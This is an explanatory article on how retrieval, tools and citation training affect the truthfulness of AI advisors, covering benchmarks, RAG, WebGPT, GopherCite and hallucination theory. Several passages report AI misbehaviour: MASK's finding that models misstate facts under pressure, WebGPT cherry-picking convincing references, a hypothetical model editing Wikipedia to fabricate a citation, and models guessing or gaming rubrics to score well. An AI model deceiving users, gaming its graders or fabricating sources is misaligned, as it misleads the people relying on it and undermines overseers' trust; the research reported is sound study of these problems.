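# Truthful AI Advisors Built on Retrieval, Knowledge Bases and Tools, and What Public Trust in Them Requires

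## What is a scaffolded AI advisor, and why would it be more truthful?

A scaffolded AI advisor is an AI system that people consult for facts, or for guidance based on facts, and that combines a language model with other components. A language model is a program that produces text a word or part of a word at a time. The scaffolding is everything outside the model that helps it answer: a search engine, stored documents, a calculator, checks on the finished answer, and the software that connects these parts. Examples include a chatbot that searches the web before answering a question about two medicines, and a hospital assistant that answers only from the hospital's own guidelines.

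Much scaffolding uses retrieval, in which software finds passages relevant to the question and gives them to the model before it answers. The passages may come from the open web or from a knowledge base, which is a maintained collection of facts or documents with rules about what can be added. The model can also make a tool call, which is a request for another program to do something, such as run a calculation or query a database. Without retrieval or tools, the model gives a closed-book answer, using only what it learned in training.

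### What goes wrong with memory

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, most of it from the web. The model learns facts as a by-product, because storing the capital of France helps it predict sentences about France. But OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that nothing in the text marks statements as true or false. Larger models stop making spelling mistakes because spelling follows patterns, but no pattern predicts a stranger's birthday, so a model that encountered the date once or never in training can only produce a plausible one. When OpenAI's researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of a colleague's doctoral dissertation, it gave three different titles, all false. The underlying paper, also called *Why language models hallucinate*, shows that the training objective would produce errors even if the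 training text contained none.

Language models often guess instead of abstaining, which means declining to answer because the evidence is too weak. Part of the reason is that they are trained on text written by people, and Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, point out that people say "I don't know" about different things than a model would need to. Tests that score only accuracy make this worse because they give no credit for abstaining. A model that guesses a birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of earning a point, while a model that abstains has none. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that such tests reward unwarranted guessing. OpenAI reports that on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, its o4-mini model answered 24% correctly and its newer gpt-5-thinking-mini 22%. But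 o4-mini almost never abstained and got 75% wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% and got 26% wrong.

A model's memory also goes out of date, because its training text stops at some cutoff date. Models often misstate that date. *LLMLagBench* (2025) describes models that give too early a cutoff while making up events far beyond their training period, and warns that a model may use outdated medical knowledge in a recommendation without saying so. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) separates stale recall, where the model names someone who did hold a post at the time of training, from confabulation, where it names someone who appears nowhere in the record. Sometimes a model gives an outdated fact even though the newer one is recoverable from its memory. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) found that putting a date in front of the question brought out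 the newer fact in 61–81% of such cases.

The obvious remedy is to let the model look up answers. On *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a cleaned-up version of the same kind of test, the best score among the leading models of the time was 55.6 out of 100 without tools, and performance with tools was nearly perfect. But the test uses short questions with a single settled answer, which are about the easiest kind for a search engine.

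### Truthful, honest and supported

Evans and colleagues call a system truthful if it avoids stating falsehoods, and honest if it asserts only what it believes. For any statement S:

- Truthful: if the system states S, then S is true.
- Honest: if the system states S, then the system believes S.

A model that learned a medical myth in training and repeats it is honest but not truthful. One reason to prefer truthfulness as the target is that anyone can check a statement against the world without first settling what it means for a program to believe something. A system can also satisfy an honesty rule by coming to believe a false statement that training rewards it for making.

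A model can have accurate beliefs without being honest about them. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) put models in a scenario that gave them a reason to misstate a fact, then asked about the same fact in neutral terms and compared the answers. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest under pressure (−0.60). Good documentation doesn't fix this by itself, because a model can be given the right passage and still write whatever the situation rewards.

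A claim is supported if the cited source backs it up, whether or not the claim is true. An answer that accurately quotes a dose from an old guideline is supported but false if doctors have since halved that dose. A true claim can also be unsupported, as when its citation leads to a page about something else. The word "hallucination" is ambiguous because it can mean a made-up statement that is false or one that the given sources don't support.

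### Would a bigger model be enough?

In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) argued against waiting for larger models to solve all these problems, which was the natural response at the time, and built a test of their argument. Scale should help with errors that come from learning the training text badly, as when OpenAI's GPT-3 answered 14812 for 1241 × 123 (the product is 152,643). But a model can also make errors because it has learned the text well. Many people have written that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, so a model that is better at imitating human text is more likely to repeat the claim. Lin and colleagues call these errors imitative falsehoods, and they predicted that larger models would produce more of them.

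TruthfulQA has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law, finance and conspiracy theories. The researchers wrote questions that some people would answer falsely, tried them on GPT-3, and threw out the ones it consistently got right, which left 437. They then used this experience to write 380 more without trying them on the model. An answer counts as truthful if it avoids asserting anything false, so "No comment" always counts as truthful. A second score records whether the answer was informative.

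The largest models were generally the least truthful. The smallest GPT-3 model gave true answers to 37% of the questions and the largest to 20%. To check that odd phrasing wasn't causing the larger models' errors, Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in questions to turn them into ordinary trivia, and the larger models did better on those. But some of the decline reflects small models dodging the question. From the smallest model to the largest, the share of informative answers rose from 73% to 98%, and the share of answers both true and informative rose slightly, from 14% to 18%.

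The comparison between the best model (58% truthful) and a person (94%) needs similar care. The 58% came from the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers. Compared with the default prompt, that prompt nearly tripled the share of true answers, mostly because the model declined to answer more often. The share of answers both true and informative rose only from 18% to 21%. The person scored 87% on that combined measure, but had internet access and a suggested two minutes per question, while the models had no search engine.

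WebGPT, a GPT-3-based model with a text browser, did best among a first batch of newer systems, and several of the largest models in that batch improved with size again, though slowly. In January 2025, *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* reported that the top scorers were now often the most capable models in general, and that the strongest one tested was probably close to a human baseline. The old trend had disappeared even for base models, which are trained only to predict the next word. Base models still scored well below chat models of similar general ability, which suggests that the later training stages, where developers can reward truthful answers directly, contribute a lot to truthfulness.

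These scores need some discounting. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, 2025) showed that simple rules could score 79.6% on the older multiple-choice version without seeing the question. The benchmark's makers found little sign that models were exploiting this, but replaced that version with a two-option one. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) then found that a simple classifier could tell the new version's true answers from its false ones 68.9% of the time, also without the question. It did so mostly by counting negations, which works because the true answer to a question that invites a myth often starts with "no". *HalluLens* (2025) adds that some reference answers are wrong or outdated.

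A good score on one-line questions also doesn't carry over to the messier questions people ask. *MedRedFlag* (2026) tested models on health questions that rest on a false assumption. GPT-5 addressed the assumption in 88% of cases but accommodated it in 73%, so it often did both.

The strong form of the 2021 argument, that scale makes models less truthful, did not hold up. Two less dramatic limits remain, and they are probably harder to escape. A larger model still has no memory of events that happened after its training, and size helps least with arbitrary facts that the training text mentions once or never.

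### Moving the problem to the sources

Evans and colleagues propose retrieval in a single paragraph, as part of a list that also includes better training text and human feedback that penalises falsehoods. The system would retrieve facts from a textbook or an article instead of generating a statement from long-term memory. They say this would shift much of the problem of truth to the construction of reliable sources, without eliminating it. They think this shift "might be a helpful way to decompose or frame the problem".

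Nobody can open a model and correct a single belief the way an editor corrects a page. But people can read, date, dispute and replace the sources a scaffolded advisor uses, and a correction reaches the next answer without retraining the model. They can also record where a fact came from, and Evans and colleagues suggest that tracking this provenance could help society as a whole to be more truthful.

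They also name two drawbacks. First, a system that sticks to its sources may avoid falsehoods even on unfamiliar topics, but it becomes less useful if it refuses every question that isn't very close to one the sources answer. At the extreme, a system that makes no statements is perfectly truthful. Second, they expected AI systems to eventually write most of the text on the web, which would make that text hard to filter for accuracy. Lin and colleagues suggested adding retrieval to other methods on a similar condition, that the model can avoid unreliable sources.

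### Four links, and an invented example

For a looked-up answer to leave someone better informed, four things have to go right:

1. The source is right.
2. The search finds the right passage in it.
3. The model reports the passage faithfully.
4. The reader trusts the answer to the right degree.

An invented example shows how the first three combine. A pension office runs an advisor over its own web pages, and its staff test each part separately. The pages state the current rule correctly for 95% of questions. Search brings up the right page for 80%. Given the right page, the model reports it faithfully 90% of the time. Multiplying gives

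0.95 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.684,

or 684 right answers per 1,000 questions, from three parts that each looked decent on their own.

This multiplication assumes that failures at one link have nothing to do with failures at the next. (It would be exact if the staff had measured each rate only on the questions that got through the previous link, but they tested the parts separately.) In practice the failures tend to cluster. A question from someone who worked in two countries is likely to have a worse page behind it, and to be harder both to search for and to summarise. Suppose half the questions are common and half unusual, with the same averages as before:

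| Invented figures | Source right | Passage found | Reported faithfully | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common questions | 100% | 95% | 98% | 93% |
| Unusual questions | 90% | 65% | 82% | 48% |
| Both, averaged | 95% | 80% | 90% | 71% |

The overall figure rises only from 68% to 71%. But the advisor is now excellent on ordinary questions and slightly worse than a coin flip on unusual ones, and it sounds equally confident on both.

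The multiplication also leaves out the model's memory. In the simple version, search misses on 200 of the 1,000 questions. If the advisor could recognise every miss and answer those questions from memory, and memory were right half the time, it would gain 100 right answers and reach 784, with 216 wrong. If it declined to answer those 200 instead, it would give 684 right answers and only 116 wrong ones. Which is better depends on how much harm a wrong pension answer does. Memory can sometimes make up for a bad passage too. If a page has a misprint, a model that met the correct rule many times in training may answer correctly anyway.

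The same interaction can also introduce errors. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) is named after cases where an outdated document overrides an answer the model would have got right. A model that always defers to its documents can't correct their mistakes, but one that favours its memory brings back the errors the documents were meant to fix.

The fourth link stays out of the product because it affects only what happens after the answer is given, not whether the answer is right. Warranted trust is trust that matches how reliable the system is on the question being asked. A pensioner who hears that the advisor is right about 70% of the time and applies that figure to every question will doubt good answers to common questions and put too much trust in bad answers to unusual ones. Overreliance means accepting a wrong answer when one could have noticed the error, and here the pensioner might have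 noticed it just by opening the page that the answer cited.

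## How does a model look up sources, use tools and learn to cite?

The simplest systems look up sources once, before the model writes anything. The standard design comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, who called it retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. It has five steps:

1. Software splits the documents into short passages. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia, as it stood in December 2018, into 21 million passages of 100 words.
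2. An encoder, which is a small model that outputs numbers instead of text, turns each passage into a vector (a long list of numbers).
3. A second encoder turns the question into a vector of the same length. Software multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the results, and ranks the passages by this sum, called the inner product.
4. The best few passages go into the prompt, the text that the model reads before it answers.
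5. The model writes the answer.

The encoders learn from questions paired with passages that answer them, so a question and its answer get similar vectors. This lets search match meaning as well as wording, so a question about "retirement age" can find a passage about when people may claim a pension, even if the two share no words. An older method, BM25, ranks passages by the words they share with the question, and many systems still use it.

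Splitting a page into passages can separate a rule from its exception, and a search may then return only the rule.

### How the passages affect the answer

In the original design, the model reads the question together with one passage at a time, and the system then combines the results:

p(answer | question) ≈ Σ p(passage | question) × p(answer | question, passage)

The Σ sums over the top few passages. The first factor is the passage's share of the search weight, which is e raised to the power of its inner product, divided by the sum of those exponentials for all the top passages. The second factor is the probability that the model gives this answer after reading that passage. The formula is approximate because it ignores every passage below the cut-off.

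In the earlier example of the invented pension office, someone asks at what age they can claim, and the right answer is 67. Search returns the current page, with an inner product of 5.00, and an old page that nobody took down, with 4.15. These scores give weights of 0.70 and 0.30.

| Invented figures | Weight | "67" | "65" | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current page | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
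| Old page | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Combined | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.05 |

The probability of "67" is 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.69, so the advisor most likely gets it right. With the two weights swapped, "67" falls to 0.41 and "65" rises to 0.54, so the answer is probably wrong even though the model reads both pages as well as before.

The formula also lets the search part learn from the answers. Lewis and colleagues trained the system on pairs of questions and answers without marking which passages were relevant. If a passage made the right answer more likely, training increased that passage's weight. They kept the passage vectors fixed and trained only the question encoder and the model that writes the answer.

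The system still relies partly on memory. On one set of questions, it correctly answered 11.8% of those for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. Lewis and colleagues also built a version that recalculates the weights for every word, which shows the mixing directly. As it wrote a quiz clue about Hemingway, the weight moved to a passage mentioning *The Sun Also Rises* when the title began, then evened out after the first word, when the model could finish the title from memory.

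Later systems mostly dropped the sum and gave the model all the passages together, a change that *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025) dates to 2021. This makes it easier to combine facts from several sources. But the passages no longer have separate weights, so nothing in the calculation shows which one an answer came from. The model therefore has to learn to write correct citations as part of its text. *BERAG* (2026) goes back to processing each document separately and updates the documents' weights as the model writes the answer, but systems still usually put all the passages in one prompt.

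### Tool calls

Models can use other tools besides search. In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) gave a model with 6.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) a calculator, a calendar, a translator, a question-answering system and a Wikipedia search. To call a tool, the model writes the tool's name and input as text. For example, in a sentence saying that 400 of 1400 participants passed a test, it writes `Calculator(400 / 1400) →` just before the percentage. At the arrow, the software pauses the model, runs the calculator and inserts the result, 0.29. The model then writes "29%".

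Schick and colleagues wanted the model to learn when a tool call is useful without having people label thousands of examples. They showed it a few example calls for each tool and had it insert candidate calls into ordinary web text. Software ran every call, and the researchers compared how well the model predicted the next words with and without the result. They kept a call if its result improved the prediction by at least a set margin, then trained the model on the text with those calls included.

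This works well when the text goes on to state what the tool returned. Looking up the length of the Nile helps a lot if the next words are "6,853 kilometers". But the test measures whether a result helps predict the text, not whether it is true or relevant. For example, an article headed "Catch this fast train to success!" triggered a search that returned the chart history of a pop single, which still improved the prediction a little.

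On one set of arithmetic word problems, the trained model scored 40.4%, against 14.8% with its tools switched off and 14.0% for GPT-3, which is about 25 times larger. It did less well at looking up facts, trailing GPT-3 on all three sets of general questions. Schick and colleagues blamed a basic search engine and the model's inability to rephrase a query or browse the results. They allowed the model one tool call per input, and it couldn't use one tool's output as another's input because the training text contained no examples of that.

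### Agents that search more than once

Some questions need several searches. Suppose a person who worked in two countries asks about their pension. The rule may be in a treaty that the question doesn't name, so the model has to find the treaty first and then search it for the rule.

Agents look up sources in a loop, and *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes one version. The model first writes out some reasoning. If it lacks a fact, it writes a query between two markers. Software detects the markers, runs the search and pastes the results into the text. The model reads them and either writes another query or gives its final answer. If it writes neither, the software inserts a line telling it to think again. The loop ends when the model answers or uses up a fixed number of actions.

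So the model controls when to search, what to search for and when to stop. Agents can also choose among sources. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, trained an agent with four kinds of action: think, call a tool, answer, and cite. Its tools search the web, open a page and search scientific papers. Without a hand-written rule for choosing between them, the agent chose the paper search 90% of the time on questions about scientific literature and used the web tools for about 55% of its calls on more general questions.

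### Inside a deep research system

DR Tulu uses one model for all the work. Other deep research systems divide the work among several agents, each a model that has its own instructions and sees only part of the work. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) analyzed three open-source systems that led a public ranking in May 2026: Nvidia's AI-Q, ModelScope's MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. They found that the agents had much the same roles in each system.

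- A planner outlines the report before the main research starts. AI-Q has a separate agent for this, while in MS-Agent the orchestrator writes the plan before anyone has searched the web.
- A searcher takes the pages that a search engine returns and cuts them down to summaries and short extracts.
- A researcher turns the searcher's output into notes with citations.
- An orchestrator assembles the notes into the final report and revises it over several rounds. MS-Agent also has a reporter, which writes one chapter at a time.

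The developers often use cheaper models for the roles below the orchestrator. MS-Agent uses the smallest version of GPT-5 as its searcher, a medium one as its reporter and the full model as its orchestrator. TrajectoryKit instead uses one small open model throughout.

This division lets a system cover far more pages than one model could read in a single prompt. But the agent that writes the report may never see the sources. It may be working from notes on summaries of pages, and each handover has to preserve both the fact and its citation. Hirsch and colleagues compare this to a game of telephone. Agents that summarised one document at a time made few mistakes, but most of the others made many. Hirsch and colleagues raised citation recall by 5% by giving the orchestrator raw extracts instead of the researcher agent's notes and telling it not to use information that came without a citation.

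### Learning from human raters

Training a model only to predict text doesn't teach it to operate a browser or to prefer good sources. The first large attempts to teach both relied on people.

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a text-based web browser. At each step, the model received the question, part of the current page and a summary of its actions so far. It could then search, click a link, scroll, find a phrase, go back or quote a passage to save it as a reference. When the model stopped browsing, it wrote an answer from its saved references.

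Training began with about 6,000 demonstrations, in which people used the same browser to answer questions. Nearly all the questions came from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. After the model learned to imitate the demonstrations, people compared about 21,500 pairs of its answers, with references attached, and said which was better overall.

The researchers used most of these comparisons to train a reward model, which reads an answer and its references and gives them a score. The difference between two scores predicts which answer a person would prefer:

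p(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score A − score B))

An answer that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred. The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and returned the one with the highest score. Raters preferred the selected answers to the same model's single answers 68% of the time. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model itself to make high-scoring answers more likely, helped less (58%).

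Raters preferred WebGPT's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. Imitation alone wouldn't normally get a model past 50%, so WebGPT probably learned something from the comparisons that it hadn't learned from the demonstrations. Raters also preferred its answers to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time, with WebGPT's citations removed for fairness. Nakano and colleagues trust the second figure less, because many of the Reddit answers were low-effort and recognizable by their style.

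GopherCite, the DeepMind system described in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022), took a narrower approach. It passed the question to Google unchanged and didn't browse. It gave the results to a model with 280 billion parameters, which wrote an answer followed by a quotation from one of the pages. While the model was quoting, software restricted it to words that continued an exact match with the page. The model therefore couldn't invent a quotation, but it could still choose one that didn't support its claim.

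Raters therefore judged whether each response was a plausible reply and whether the quotation was enough to show that the whole answer was true. They also picked the better of two responses. The reward model learned from 33,242 rated pairs. In tests, raters found the best answers both plausible and supported 80% of the time on 115 short factual questions, and 67% of the time on 121 questions from ELI5. Human-written answers with human-chosen evidence scored 83.5% on the factual questions. With samples this small, the margins of error are 6 or 7 points either way.

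GopherCite could also abstain, returning "I don't know" when the reward model scored its best answer below a threshold. When the threshold was set so that the system attempted 70% of the questions, more than 90% of its factual answers and more than 80% of its ELI5 answers passed. Developers can choose how often the system abstains by moving the threshold.

An answer can count as supported in these percentages and still be false. On the TruthfulQA questions about common misconceptions, raters accepted 59.3% of GopherCite's answers as plausible and supported, but only 22.2% were true and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page that reported the advertising slogan. Menick and colleagues think that requiring a quote with each answer encourages such errors. If no page states that Red Bull doesn't make people grow wings, the model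 has nothing to quote for the true answer.

### Rewards without raters

By 2025 researchers had begun training search agents with automatic rewards, which are much cheaper than people. Search-R1 uses about the simplest reward possible. The model gets a point if its final answer exactly matches the reference answer and nothing otherwise, even if it wrote a sensible query or found a good source. The only other refinement is that training ignores the pasted-in search results, since the model didn't write them. Even so, Jin and colleagues report that a 7-billion-parameter model improved by an average of 41% over versions that used ordinary retrieval, across seven sets of questions. *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025) found that training with a strong search engine makes learning more stable.

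Checking for an exact match can grade a short answer, such as a year, but not a three-page report. For long answers, Shao and colleagues use rubrics, which list specific things that a good answer to a particular question should contain or avoid. Another model scores the answer on each item as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the reward is a weighted average of these scores. At each training step, a model compares several new answers to the same question and writes new rubric items that separate the better answers from the worse. Some of these items catch cheating, such as copying retrieved text word for word so that every citation looks accurate.

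Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested whether a model that learns to find right answers also learns to cite what it used. They had a model answer from five passages, with a citation for each sentence. Then they copied four words of the answer into a passage the model hadn't cited and asked again. In one case, the model had named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. After the researchers pasted four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, though the Ledger article was still there.

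The citation followed the planted words for 9% to 15% of the sentences on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on web text. Khan and Bhuyan then ran the same test on three search agents that other teams had trained from this model by reinforcement learning, including Search-R1. None did detectably better than the original, and one did slightly worse on the web text. The experiment would probably have detected an improvement of 7 percentage points or more, but not one of 2 or 3.

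This result calls for caution because the models were small and the researchers supplied the passages, so the agents couldn't search as they had learned to. The moved citation also may not be a fault, since the cartoon passage does contain the planted words and the agents were told to answer from the passages. Still, the finding fits the reward, which doesn't penalize an agent for citing the wrong passage when its answer is right.

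Several newer methods therefore score the citations themselves. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) breaks a report into claims and has a judge model mark each cited claim as fully supported (1), partly supported (0.5) or unsupported (0). For a claim without a citation, the judge decides whether it needed one. A separate score measures whether the cited extracts are relevant, so the model can't gain by citing unrelated sources.

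*RSAT* (2026) applies the idea to tables, where a model can cite individual cells. Its reward adds up scores for whether the answer is accurate, whether the cited cells exist and whether they support the claim. A model could easily score well on support by citing the whole table, so another term favours citing few cells. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026), which trains models to write and answer peer reviews, similarly penalises a response with more than 3.5 citations per source.

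*ATTRICITE* (2026) gives a model a passage from a published paper and rewards it only for finding the work that the passage cites, which avoids having to judge whether a source supports a claim. This reward is hard to game, but it assumes that the cited work is the right source and that no other source would be acceptable.

It isn't clear how much these extra rewards help. *DEEPRUBRIC* adapted its citation reward from the one in DR Tulu. When Shao and colleagues split a training run in two and removed the citation reward from one branch, the two branches performed about equally well. That doesn't contradict Khan and Bhuyan, because the rubrics already reward much more than a matching answer, and the comparison measured the overall quality of the reports, not whether the model had used the passages it cited.

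### Sources that convince

Nakano and colleagues raised a deeper objection to their own method, that raters see only the references the model saved. Training therefore encourages models to "cherry-pick references that they expect labelers to find convincing", whether or not those references fairly represent the evidence. An answer can be badly one-sided even if every quotation is genuine and every claim is supported. Menick and colleagues give the example of citing a single study when several others had failed to replicate it. Their reward model had the same limitation as the raters, because they showed it only the quotation, not the rest of the page.

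Even a slight preference among raters can make a system that picks the top-scoring answer return one-sided answers much more often than the model writes them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model writes a one-sided answer one time in ten, and that raters prefer it to a balanced one 60% of the time. By the formula above, one-sided answers would then score about 0.4 points higher. If the answers differed in no other way, a system that returns the highest-scoring of 64 answers would return a one-sided one whenever the 64 included one, which is 99.9% of the time. Real answers differ in many other ways, which would dilute the effect.

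Nakano and colleagues saw early signs of the problem in WebGPT, which usually accepted the assumptions built into a question and sometimes quoted very unreliable sources. When asked about dreaming of something and making a wish, it replied that the power of thought can make a wish come true. They expected these failures to get worse with more capable models and more contested questions. WebGPT could only search and follow links, but they also described an extreme case in which a model that could fill in web forms might edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference. If the model ever stumbled on this trick, training would reinforce it.

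References are still useful. Raters find it much easier to judge whether a source supports a claim than whether the claim is true, and they agree with each other more often. WebGPT, with its references, also gave more true answers on TruthfulQA than GPT-3 did without them. Because the objection is about what raters can't see, most proposed remedies try to show them more.

The best-known proposal is debate, in which a second model looks for evidence against the first model's claim and a judge sees both sides. A rater who reads the one successful study would then also read about the failed replications. Menick and colleagues add that debate could help with claims that no single quotation can prove, such as that no US president was ever an AI researcher. The claim would stand if an opponent searched for a counterexample and found none. Both teams proposed debate as future work and didn't test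 it. A judge who is misled by a convincing quotation may also be misled by a convincing opponent, and the opponent can only present evidence that its own search finds.

Another remedy, which has at least been tested, is to give the grader its own evidence. Shao and colleagues wrote some of their rubrics after a separate web search on the question, so the grader could penalise an answer for omitting something important that the search had found. After a short training run, these rubrics led to an average score of 56.7 across four tests of long answers, compared with 55.6 for rubrics that a model wrote from memory and 54.7 before the run. The gain is small, and the tests measured general quality, so this is only weak evidence that the answers became more balanced.

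Menick and colleagues consider it a failure for a system to present one side of a contested question as fact, or a majority opinion as the truth. They think an opposing model could point out that a claim is contested, but that deciding how to answer such questions will take research into society as well as into models.

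## What does lookup add that a bigger model does not?

Larger models answer more factual questions correctly, but whether they could replace retrieval depends on which facts people ask about. Models do fairly well on facts that thousands of web pages repeat and much worse on facts that only a few pages mention, and increasing model size narrows this gap slowly.

### Common facts and rare ones

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted how many documents in a model's training text were relevant to each of thousands of quiz questions. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The count is rough, because when they checked 300 such documents by hand, only about 60% had some relevant information and 33% had enough to answer the question. Even so, accuracy clearly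 rose with the count. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, got about 25% of questions right when there were ten relevant documents and over 55% when there were 10,000.

People who had the background text in front of them did best on questions about rare facts, which suggests that these questions are not simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents. It hardly changed on questions that had only a few, because the model already did badly on those.

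On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose by about the same amount each time its size grew tenfold. If that trend continued, it would need more than 10^18 parameters to match a person. The paper's introduction gives 10^15, which is still over 5,000 times the size of the largest BLOOM. Either figure is a poor forecast for today's models, because developers have since changed much more than size. Training on more text of the same kind wouldn't have helped much either, since facts that were rare in one large collection were usually rare in the others.

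Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, used the monthly views of a subject's Wikipedia page to estimate how much the web discusses it. Their test, PopQA, has 14,000 questions, such as who directed a certain film. Nearly all the improvement from larger models came on questions about popular subjects. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, a model with 6 billion parameters got 15% right, one with 20 billion got 16%, and GPT-3 got 19%.

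Kandpal and colleagues disagree with that last point and describe model size as highly beneficial for rare facts. The two teams measured rarity differently and used different questions, so both could be right about their own data. They agree that retrieval is more promising than a bigger model. In Mallen and colleagues' tests, a model with 2.7 billion parameters and one retrieved Wikipedia passage beat GPT-3 without a passage, overall and on the least popular subjects. When Kandpal and colleagues gave models the paragraph containing the answer, the models did better on rare facts than on common ones, as people did. Giving models three paragraphs from an ordinary BM25 search also removed most of the disadvantage on rare facts, though the search was slightly worse at finding those facts.

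### Why some facts can't be learned

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives a statistical reason for these errors. Suppose a training text states 1,000 birthdays (the numbers are invented). Celebrities' birthdays appear repeatedly, but 200 of the statements are about people whose birthday appears only once. A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses this share, 20%, to estimate the chance that the next birthday statement would be about someone new. If so many birthdays appear only once, there are probably many others that the text doesn't include.

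A model that imitates its training text well will also produce birthdays for people absent from that text about 20% of the time. No pattern links a person to a birthday, so nearly all of those birthdays will be false. The errors fall mainly on facts that were absent from training. The number of facts that appeared exactly once is useful only for estimating how many were absent.

OpenAI's 2025 paper extends the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". With at least 99% probability,

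error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose question appears only once, E is the number of possible wrong answers, and N is the number of training examples. The last term, δ, measures how far the model is from being calibrated, which roughly means giving each kind of answer as often as the training text does. For birthdays, E is 364. With s at 20%, N at 100 million and δ at zero, the bound is

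0.200 − 0.0055 − 0.0146 ≈ 0.18,

so the model is wrong at least 18% of the time. The same theorem shows that a calibrated model can get its error rate down to about 20% in this case, so there isn't much slack.

The formula does not include the number of parameters. A larger model can store more of what the text contains, but it can't recover an arbitrary fact that the text leaves out. Adding more text may also help less than one would hope. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many kinds of data, a constant share of items appears exactly once, however large the collection grows.

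The bound applies to models that have completed only the first stage of training. Later training can reduce errors by making the model less calibrated, for example by teaching it to abstain. OpenAI's paper notes that it would be easy to build a system that never makes things up by using a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and having it say "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system would consist almost entirely of lookup and tools, and would be useless for any question they couldn't answer.

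Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for models to invent the titles of books and articles, since most titles appear in many places. Models may invent them anyway because they have too few parameters to store everything in their training text. In that case, looking titles up would help even if the database contained nothing beyond that text. So lookup can supply facts the model didn't retain from training, as well as facts that were never in the training text.

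*Innovation* (2026) points out that the original theory counts a statement as a fact if it belongs to the body of text that the training documents come from. By this definition, a model that learns from Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it writes something that Wikipedia doesn't contain, even if the statement is true, but not when it copies an error from Wikipedia. Strictly, then, the theory is about unsupported statements. OpenAI's paper applies it to false statements by assuming that the training text has no errors, and predicts that real training text will lead to more false statements.

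### When a guess pays

Developers could train models to abstain when they lack a fact, but they also want high scores on well-known tests. OpenAI's paper looked at ten popular tests and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth may give some. Its proposed fix is to state a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions for each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

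p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t.

With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper gives 2, which doesn't match its own formula.) A model that is 80% sure has an expected score of 0.80 − 0.20 × 3 = 0.20 points, so it should answer. One that is 60% sure has an expected score of 0.60 − 0.40 × 3 = −0.60 points, so it should abstain. At 75%, answering and abstaining have the same expected score. On ordinary tests, t is zero, so any guess with a chance of being right is worth making.

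Penalizing wrong answers can reverse the ranking in the SimpleQA results given earlier. On accuracy alone, o4-mini beats gpt-5-thinking-mini by 24% to 22%, but it got 75% of questions wrong, compared with 26% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. If each correct answer earned 1 point and each wrong answer lost 3, then per 100 questions o4-mini would score 24 − 225 = −201 and gpt-5-thinking-mini would score 22 − 78 = −56.

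Even when a model can use a search engine, a test that scores a blank answer as zero still rewards guessing if the search finds nothing useful.

### What today's models know from memory

SimpleQA's original scoring has become less informative as models have improved, and newer tests put more weight on whether a model guesses. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tests factual recall in business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't get right, including those it answered partially or not at all.

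This rate varies widely among leading models. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that in November GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports late-October rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

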